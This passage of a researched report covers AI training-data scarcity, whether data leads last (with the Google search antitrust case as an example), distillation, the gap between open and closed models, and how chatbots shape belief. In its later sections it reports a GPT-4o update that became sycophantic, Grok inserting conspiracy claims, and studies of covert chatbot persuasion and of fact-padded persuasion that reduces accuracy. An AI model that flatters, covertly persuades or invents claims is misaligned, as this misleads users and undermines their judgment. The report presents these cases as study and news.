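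Lookup therefore reduces the value of having trained on a text, as long as rivals can access the text when a user asks about it. If a geological survey keeps its reports online, a start-up's chatbot can use them almost as well as a chatbot trained on every page. If a company holds the only scan of a text, its rivals cannot look it up. Some sources allow only partial access. HathiTrust's search, for example, lists the pages of a copyrighted book that contain a word but does not display them. Lookup also does little to improve general ability, so a model that reasons badly will reason badly about the passage it finds.

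### Facts recorded in one place

No method that starts from existing digital text can produce a fact that exists only on paper. A rewriting model cannot reword the checklist if it never receives it, and a model asked to list New Guinea's languages will produce a plausible mix of real and invented names. Practice tasks need someone who knows the answers. A data owner using FlexOlmo and a search tool both need the document.

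Offline, a rival can still find another copy, borrow one from a library, or pay someone to collect the facts again. Linguists could survey the region again, but they could not record how people spoke in 1975 or interview speakers of a language that has since died out. If only one document contains the measurements of a glacier that has melted or the minutes of a meeting whose participants are dead, it cannot be replaced.

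The table sets each substitute against the four kinds of scarcity.

| Substitute | Too little text overall | Too little good text | Too little on a subject or in a language | Too little free of AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | Helps for a few passes | Helps, if the text is good | Adds no facts | Helps |
| Rewriting existing text | Helps a lot | Improves poor pages | Improves recall but adds no facts | Makes it worse |
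| Generating new text | Helps in small shares | Mixed results | Risks invented facts | Makes it worse |
| Practice tasks and experts | Reduces the need for text | Strong in maths and code | Helps where experts know the subject | Helps if people write the tasks |
| Free collections | Adds a few trillion tokens | Helps | Good for older periods, weak on recent work | Helps |
| Pirate libraries | Adds many modern books, at high legal risk | Helps | Covers digitized titles only | Helps for older books |
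| FlexOlmo | Helps if large owners join | Helps | Helps if the owner agrees | Depends on the owner's archive |
| Looking texts up | Does not help | Does not help | Helps if the text is digital and open to rivals | Does not help |

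## Whether a lead in data lasts

A company that holds the only scan of a document has facts its rivals cannot replace, but they may still overcome its advantage. An advantage is lasting if it persists after competitors have had the time and the reason to respond, for instance by buying similar data, copying the product or building a stronger model without the data. A shorter lead is a head start, like the one BloombergGPT had in finance for less than a year.

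A company can also stay ahead even if rivals eventually match every model it makes. If rivals match each new model four months after its release, but the leader releases a better one every four months, customers who want the best model will always buy from the leader. The company would lose this lead soon after it stopped improving its models.

### When learning from customers protects a firm

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have studied firms that improve their products by learning from customer data. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, they tell executives that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". In their formal model, published in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), two firms compete over time, and each one's product becomes more valuable to customers as the firm accumulates data.

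How long a lead in data lasts depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of more data levels off. A smart thermostat needs only a few days to learn when a household likes the heating on, so a rival's thermostat soon works just as well. A firm keeps its lead longer if more data continues to produce improvements that customers notice.

It also matters whether a firm pools its customers' data to improve the product for everyone or uses each customer's data to adapt the product to that customer. Hagiu and Wright call the first across-user learning and the second within-user learning. A music service that has adapted to a listener's taste is hard for that listener to leave, but this gives the service no advantage in attracting new listeners.

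Customers' expectations can strengthen a lead. If people expect one firm's product to improve fastest, they may choose it before it is the best, and their use then supplies the data that makes it the best. This resembles the network effect of a telephone system, which becomes more useful as more people join. But a telephone system gains value directly from each new member, while a firm that learns from data has to turn the data into a better product first, and it can fail to do so. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) sets out this difference in diagrams.

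Data can also go stale, and rivals may be able to buy equivalent data or copy the improvements without having any data at all.

### Two firms and two learning curves

Suppose firm A records ten million customer sessions a year and firm B records one million. D is the number of sessions, in millions, that a firm has collected so far. On a curve with a ceiling, a product's quality score is 90 × D/(D + 1), which approaches 90 as D grows. On a curve with no ceiling, the score is 50 + 10 × log₁₀ D, so every tenfold increase in data adds ten points.

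| Year | Flattening curve: A | B | Gap | No ceiling: A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8 | 45.0 | 36.8 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 75.0 | 13.2 | 67.0 | 57.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 81.8 | 7.3 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 3.8 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 10.0 |

On the flattening curve, A's lead nearly disappears, although A still has ten times as much data. On the other curve, each tenfold increase in data adds ten points, so A's lead never shrinks. That curve also has diminishing returns, so diminishing returns alone do not remove an advantage.

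The example assumes that customers don't switch. If A's better product attracts B's customers in the first few years, B collects less data and catches up more slowly, or runs out of money before it catches up. A's temporary lead in quality can then become a permanent lead in market share.

If a session is useful for only one year, A always has ten million useful sessions and B one million, so the gap on the flattening curve stays at 36.8 points. But a newcomer that won over A's customers would catch up within a year, because A's older records would be worthless. Data that goes stale this quickly therefore protects the firm with the most users today, but not a firm that has only a large archive.

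Additional ordinary training text helps less as a developer collects more of it. Under the corrected scaling law, a developer with 1.5 trillion tokens has a loss about 0.042 higher than one with 15 trillion. If both collect ten times as much, the difference falls to about 0.018. Rare facts don't follow this kind of curve, because a developer either has the document containing the fact or lacks it.

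### What Google learned from searches

Search engines have learned from their users for more than two decades. If most people who type a phrase skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third result up. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine.

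Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile phones. Thirteen months of Google's user data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's. An economist for the government found that 93 per cent of 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into Google or Bing had appeared only on Google, and fewer than 5 per cent only on Bing.

More data seems to help most with those unusual phrases. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, studied a small search engine called Cliqz. Its results were about as good as Google's for popular searches and worse for rare ones. When they kept the engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much user data it had, more data improved the results. The learning curve for a popular phrase flattens early, but a phrase nobody has typed before starts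 a new curve, and Google collects far more of these new phrases than a small search engine does.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect of data. Google's expert witness, the computer scientist Edward Fox, retrained parts of its ranking system on about as much user data as Bing has. He concluded that the difference in data explained only about 3 per cent of the gap in quality between the two search engines. Google paid for the experiment, which covered only some of the ways the company uses the data. Mehta still found that scale mattered, relying partly on what Google's own engineers had written. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) examined changes in how long search engines kept user records and found little evidence that shorter retention made results less accurate.

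These findings are compatible if recent data on rare searches is valuable and old data on common searches is not. Google's choices fit that reading. Navboost, a ranking system that relies on clicks, uses 13 months of data, down from 18. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the newer RankEmbed models, which match the meaning of a query to that of a page, trained on a hundredth as much data as earlier ranking models. They also gave better results. Better methods can therefore reduce how much data a rival needs.

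People also stay with Google for reasons unrelated to data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues paid American desktop users of Google to use Bing for two weeks. A third of those who accepted then preferred to keep using Bing. Simply asking Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Many people had apparently underestimated Bing because they had not tried it.

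Google's share of American searches rose from about 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020, so its lead lasted. But the lead depended on a steady supply of new searches, which Google's contracts to be the default search engine helped to secure. Search is therefore a better precedent for an AI company with a very popular chatbot than for one with a large collection of scanned books.

### The order to share search data

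In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to give certain search data to "Qualified Competitors". The data includes which links people click and how long they hover over them. Mehta called this the "bread and butter of Google's scale advantage", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. He treated some of the data as a product of Google's illegal conduct. Google does not have to share its advertising data.

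Google must also share some information from its index, the database of web pages that it searches. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, estimates that this index is at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's, partly because of the access that websites give Google's crawler. The institute criticized Mehta for cutting back the government's proposals on index and user data so far that the remedy may not work. A single snapshot of an index would also go out of date, so a competitor would need its own crawler to keep it current.

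To qualify for Google's data, a competitor must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to American national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the market for general search or search text ads, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The words "or with" leave room for chatbot makers. Google complained in January that the order would give its data to companies such as OpenAI, and that it could not recover its trade secrets if it won on appeal, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). The national security requirement probably excludes Chinese developers.

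The remedy has moved slowly. A technical committee that Google funds must help write the security rules and certify and audit the competitors. Its first three members did not begin full work until 30 March 2026. In May, the Justice Department expected competitors to receive data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Once the government settles the privacy safeguards, Google has six months to put them in place. In August, the parties were still negotiating insurance for the committee's staff and restrictions on their later employment, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Google has also told the court that enforcers want measures beyond the original order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

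MLex (2026) reported that Mehta refused in May to suspend the sharing order during the appeal because the harm Google feared was still months away. But he required the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. If the department had not given notice by 5 December 2026, no competitor could have the data before 19 January 2027.

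Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the court to stop Google sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the entire monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

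The government sued in October 2020, so competitors will have waited more than six years for any data. ChatGPT was released about two years into that wait. If a case over an AI company's data took as long, the models at issue would probably be out of use by the time the court ruled.

Even a prompt remedy could have drawbacks. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data enabled learning policy implications*, warn that forcing an incumbent to share data can leave customers worse off overall. For example, a firm that learns from each new customer has a reason to attract customers with low prices, but less of one if its rivals learn just as much. The argument is weaker for Google, since Mehta found that it had won much of its data by paying for default positions. Contrary to Google, Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work* argues that sharing data and search results is the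 part of the order most likely to help. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic probably cannot erode Google's power in search without such help, because Google can build AI answers on its own index and user data.

### Assistants that learn from use

The strongest current argument that a data lead will last is that AI products can learn from their users. Kartik Hosanagar, the Wharton professor who described how BloombergGPT lost its lead, argues that a product can stay ahead if users' actions continuously train it, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. The most widely used product would then improve fastest and attract still more users.

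Software suits this kind of loop best, because a developer can test the code an assistant writes and train on the result without asking anyone. Hosanagar thinks this explains why coding tools have improved so quickly.

Cursor, a code editor, is the clearest public example. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 the company described how it trained the feature on users' responses, rewarding suggestions they accepted and penalizing those they did not. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. Cursor could release a new version and collect enough data for the next training step in about two hours.

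A small rival could still learn a lot from much less traffic. If users accept 30 per cent of suggestions and a new version raises that to 30.3 per cent, detecting the difference reliably takes about 370,000 suggestions from each version. A competitor handling four million requests a day, a hundredth of Cursor's traffic, would have enough for both versions in under five hours.

A lead in data lasts longer for rare situations. If a particular programming problem comes up once in a million requests, Cursor sees it 400 times a day and collects 10,000 examples in 25 days. The smaller competitor sees it four times a day and needs nearly seven years. The same happens in search, where more data soon stops helping with common requests but keeps helping for longer with unusual ones.

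The developers of the leading models also collect this kind of data. In August 2025 Anthropic asked consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed. OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless users opt out. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default, which leaves a lot of the most valuable professional work out of training.

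*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At an assumed 50 tokens per message, a year of messages would come to about 47 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek's whole corpus. Most of this text is requests for help, which would make poor training material. The useful part is what users did next, such as rephrasing the question, keeping the code or giving up.

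Users' reactions can also mislead a developer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Because people like praise, having more ratings can make a company more confident in a wrong conclusion about which answers are good. A failed software test is a much more reliable signal than a user's approval.

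The history of the market only partly supports the theory. ChatGPT has had far more users than Claude since both launched. Yet Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for coding and agentic work grew quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In May 2026, Epoch AI judged Google to be behind both companies in agentic coding, where a model carries out long programming tasks on its own. If the total number of users determined which company led, OpenAI and Google would have been ahead. The kind of use may matter more than the number of users, since many of Claude's users are programmers, but Anthropic could also have led for other reasons, such as better training methods. No company has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without its users' data.

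Some of what assistants learn from a user helps only that user. Remembering someone's projects and preferences makes a chatbot inconvenient to leave, but does not improve it for new customers. A company that let people export these memories would lose most of this advantage.

### How distillation leaks a lead

When a company sells access to a model, a rival can train its own model on the answers. In the original form of this technique, called distillation, the weaker model learns to match the probabilities that the stronger one gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they collect questions and answers and train on those. Text carries less information per token than the probabilities do, but training on it still works.

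DeepSeek found that training a small model on a stronger model's answers was cheaper and more effective than repeating the process that produced the stronger model. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's answers, to train smaller open models. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on a competition mathematics exam. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47 per cent.

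The technique transfers style better than factual accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that they had gained little factual accuracy. The copies improved on the kinds of task in their training data and hardly at all on others.

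A competitor can recover only part of a private archive by questioning a model trained on it. If a model has learned a geological archive well, a competitor could ask it 100,000 questions. At 1,000 tokens an answer and $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $1,500. The competitor would get the model's mistakes along with the facts, and would miss whatever it did not know to ask about.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, a thousandth the size of DeepSeek's corpus, and cost about $480,000 at the same price. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which would add little to its data unless the company chose them very carefully.

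On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies took up the complaint, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had already answered the general charge in talks in July by describing distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). American developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the complaint is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

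People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have closed much of the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several. The official has reason to stress distillation because the government is trying to stop it, and the developers have reason to play it down. The technical evidence suggests that it is important for reasoning and agentic work, where good examples are expensive and a few hundred thousand can change a model's behaviour. It is a poor explanation for a strong base model, which still needs trillions of tokens of text.

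Developers can hide a model's reasoning, limit each account's requests and ban suspicious accounts. These steps slow copying, but a company that sells its model's answers has to show them to customers.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

If scarce data gave a few companies a lasting lead, their models should stay well ahead of open-weight ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score and measures how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score. Its 2024 report put the lag at about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months depending on the test. The lag is shorter but no longer falling in more recent measurements, including those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one by the UK's AI Security Institute reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

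| Date of report | What was measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Several tests | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's general index | 3 months, or 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index, since January | 4 months, or 8 points |
| August 2026 | Cyber capabilities, Semafor | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | About 7 months |
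| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The rows use different tests, so the later figures do not prove that the gap is widening. The two measurements on the general index differ by only one month.

*How far behind are open models* estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The difference may arise because open-weight developers are training more heavily towards the public tests, or distilling answers to similar questions. By the same analysis, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

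Measuring a lead in months also doesn't show how much better the best model is. In June 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, matching the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But the best closed model at that time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore a substitute only for companies that were satisfied with the best model from that spring.

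An older standard of capability is enough for many buyers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. By contrast, they said, nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work.

### What the small gap proves about data

Abbott, writing on the competition-law site Truth on the Market, treats the shrinking gap between the best closed and open models as the strongest evidence against data monopolies. He cites Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, in which the gap fell from 8.04 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025. He argues that if incumbents' data were decisive, the gap would have widened or at least held steady.

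Those percentages express differences in rating points on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. When the difference was 8.04 per cent, people preferred the best closed model about 63 per cent of the time. At 1.70 per cent, they preferred it about 53 per cent of the time. The 2026 edition put the gap at a little over 3 per cent in March 2026, or about 57 per cent of votes.

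The gap has held steady or widened slightly since early 2025, so by Abbott's own test the evidence is now less favourable to him. That does not show that data is responsible, because a lag of a few months could have several causes, as could the earlier narrowing.

Distillation is one reason why a small gap between leaders and followers is poor evidence of how valuable data is. If followers keep up partly by training on the leaders' answers, the leaders' data may be very valuable but hard to keep private. A follower that has to wait for a new model, query it, train on the answers and release the result could be expected to lag by roughly several months, and would rarely overtake the leader. Abbott lists distillation among the ways rivals can get round a lack of data, so he would count this in his favour. He is right that distillation helps rivals compete, but companies and governments are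 trying to stop it, so it protects competition less reliably than data that everyone can lawfully use.

The lead may come from computing power rather than data. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing equal to about 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips and Anthropic more than a million. OpenAI's total had been growing about fourfold a year, or about 1.6 times every four months. If progress depended only on computing, and everyone used it equally well, a developer four months behind would have about 63 per cent as much as the leader. The Chinese companies that make most of the best open-weight models almost certainly have much less, so they must be making up the difference in other ways, such as more efficient engineering, published research and distillation.

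Computing power does not explain the order of the leading companies either. Meta owned more AI chips than OpenAI rented at the end of 2025, although it used many of them to choose posts and advertisements. Anthropic spent only a little over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. xAI can train on X's posts, which its rivals mostly cannot, yet in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, which owns no comparable platform, for up to $15 billion a year. If X's posts gave xAI an important advantage, it would have had a strong reason to keep those chips for its own models.

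Developers can also narrow the gap by using unlicensed text. In its 2024 report on DeepSeek-VL, DeepSeek disclosed that it had taken about 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, the pirate collection that Meta also downloaded. If courts and governments enforced copyright everywhere, buying data legally might give a developer a longer lead than the present figures suggest.

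Comparing open-weight and closed models is also an imperfect way to compare developers with little data to those with a lot. Alibaba and Meta, which have released many of the best-known open-weight models, both own large platforms.

General tests barely measure coverage of specialized fields, so a developer with exclusive access to an archive on geology or maritime law could have a lasting advantage in that field without changing the gap in test scores. The lead would last until the owner sold the archive to someone else, a rival found another copy, or the model's answers to customers had revealed enough of its contents.

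In the general market, even a lead of a few months is worth a great deal. Anthropic more than tripled its annualized revenue during a quarter in which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. To keep such a lead, a developer has to keep training better models. If it stopped, free models would match its products within a year at the current pace.

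## From holding texts to shaping what people believe

A company can influence what people believe without having better models than its rivals, either by holding a text that nobody else can read or by running a chatbot that many people consult. Most of the evidence on influence concerns popular chatbots and the instructions their owners give them, while campaigners against book destruction mostly warn about exclusive texts.

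### Four routes to influence

Suppose that in 1974 a historical society printed 300 copies of a history of its mill town. One developer has bought and pulped the last known copy, and it keeps the only scan. One chapter describes the 1931 fire that destroyed the mill and says the police suspected the owner's son.

The company's chatbot may become the only one that can answer questions about the fire. For that, the company would need to control both the scan and a product that can search it, since training on a single copy would leave little of the book in the weights. It would also need to be the only company with the text, or a rival could look up the same page. This influence is narrow because it reaches only people who ask about the town. It also shrinks as people use the chatbot, because once a resident publishes an answer in the local newspaper, other chatbots can find it.

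The company may also give answers that nobody outside it can check, as long as it holds the last copy of the book and keeps others from reading it. If its chatbot says that the police suspected the owner's brother, a resident cannot tell whether that is in the book or the model has confused two people. If the county library had a copy, a resident could easily check.

A chatbot can also shape beliefs by leaving things out. Suppose the company tells its chatbot not to link named people to crimes, a sensible rule for protecting the living. The chatbot would then describe the fire without mentioning a suspect. The company could get much the same result by training the model further or by dropping the chapter from its corpus. A popular chatbot can leave out well-documented facts too, so a company doesn't need an exclusive text to influence people this way.

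Finally, the company could alter the record. If the owner's descendants threatened to sue, the company could delete the chapter from the scan. Its lookup tool would immediately stop finding the chapter, and future models would train without it. This works only if the company has the only copy of the text, since any other copy would reveal the change.

| Route | What the company must control | Exclusive text needed? | If a library holds a copy |
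|---|---|---|---|
| Being the only system that can answer | Corpus, and a product that draws on it | Yes | A rival may be able to scan it |
| Giving answers nobody can check | Corpus | Yes | Anyone can check, though few will |
| Leaving things out | Product, weights or corpus | No | A reader can find what is missing |
| Altering the record | Corpus | Yes | A comparison exposes the change |

Omission could affect far more people than the other routes, because it works on any subject that people ask a chatbot about.

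### How much people rely on AI for information

Many Americans now use AI to look things up, but few rely on chatbots for news. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13 per cent used them for news. More people, six in ten, said they read the AI summaries that appear in search results. According to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1 per cent of Americans in an earlier Pew poll said they turned first to a chatbot for breaking news, while 36 per cent said they turned first to their preferred news organization.

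*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, reports that 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and that 1 per cent call AI their main source. The figures come from the survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets behind the institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. More people use AI to look for information in general. The institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people in six countries who did so every week more than doubled to 24 per cent in 2025.

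Developers' own data show a larger scale. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and outside work they mostly ask it for information or clarification, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* puts information-seeking at 24 per cent of use in mid-2025, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week that July, so about 4.3 billion a week would have been requests for information.

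Few of these questions are about politics. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent were about elections or voting, and in 0.01 per cent, or about 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75 per cent. An earlier analysis, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, found that only 3 per cent of political conversations ended in advice. But if half a per cent of ChatGPT's messages were about elections, that would still be 90 million messages a week.

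People could check more of these answers than they do. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 4 per cent of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19 per cent for search engines. The gap mostly reflects how few people get news from chatbots. Among the 9 per cent who do so in the countries concerned, about 44 per cent say they always or often click through, though they may overstate how often they check. A third of those who use chatbots for news also ask the chatbot whether a source is reliable, relying on the system that gave the answer to check it.

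### How far an assistant can shift opinions

Chatbots can change people's minds when researchers instruct them to and people agree to talk. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 76,977 responses from British adults to compare people who had discussed a political issue with one of 19 models to people who had not. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbot conversations to real campaign advertisements. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study of American voters in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

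Text that doesn't openly try to persuade can also influence opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written either in its default style or with a deliberate political slant.

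An accurate summary can mislead by the facts it selects. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) distinguishes cherry-picking, which means presenting only the facts that support one narrative, from omission of context, which means describing an event without the background needed to understand it. It tests for both by comparing how an assistant treats matched topics from the political left and right.

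These experiments are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose the subject and made sure people encountered the message. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups kept the unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

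The table gives most results in standard deviations, which measure a shift against the normal spread of people's answers.

| Study | What people encountered | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation with the most persuasive standard model | 11.8 points on a 100-point scale |
| Chen, Kalla and Le | A conversation about immigration | 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a campaign video |
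| Xu and colleagues | An AI summary among search results | 0.25 to 0.27 standard deviations |
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o's default history summaries, compared with Wikipedia | 0.14 standard deviations |
| Shu and colleagues | The same history with a liberal slant | 0.28 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations |

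In Velez and colleagues' yes-or-no version of the question, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. In the hidden persuasion group, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app.

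Rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people the chatbot did reach, views shifted by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth as much as they did after the open conversation. The chatbot's remarks on the subject were short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others, but their views shifted no further.

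Users were also somewhat more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Such suspicion can make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it less persuasive.

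Daniel Karell, the senior researcher on the history study, said that the effects it found were modest "but could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. Velez and colleagues did not find that effects grew over seven weekly surveys, but they tested brief remarks in conversations about other topics, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a strike reads a whole answer about it. No experiment has spent years following people who get their history from a chatbot.

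A determined company could probably shift opinion by more than 0.034 standard deviations, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained. But ordinary users might be harder to influence, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which opinions are easy to move. If a hidden campaign shifted opinion by 1 percentage point among the half of Americans who use chatbots, the overall shift would be half a point, enough to decide only a very close election.

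The ability to persuade does not seem to depend on rare texts. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most. A small open model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. At nine minutes each, the conversations took about 8,400 hours. Paying participants $12 an hour for that time would cost about $100,000, which many companies, political parties and governments could afford.

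In the same experiments, chatbots persuaded people most when they filled their replies with factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A private archive could supply claims that nobody can refute, but a company willing to deceive people could also have its chatbot invent them.

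### When companies and states change the answers

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Shu and colleagues recount that in July, Grok produced racist and antisemitic material on X after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims.

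These failures were crude enough for users to notice at once, but instructions can also have effects that take statistics to detect. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that the context Grok generates on abortion leaned towards the pro-life side. The researchers then removed Grok's guidelines one at a time. Without one particular guideline, the lean was no longer statistically significant, and removing any of the others had no comparable effect.

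The same chatbot can also behave differently in different languages. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which cites Urman and Makhortykh. Bard also gave more false information about the Russian government in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. The refusals look like a product decision, but the false information may come from Russian web pages in its training data, which any developer can collect.

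Since August 2023, China's government has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which in effect obliges them to avoid some subjects. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The app sometimes began an answer on a sensitive subject and then erased it, which suggests a filter in the product and not just a gap in what the model had learned.

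Because DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, outsiders could try to make it answer the questions it avoided. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version that it had trained further to do this. Some of the facts in that version's answers may have come from the additional training, so the release does not prove that the original weights contained all of them.

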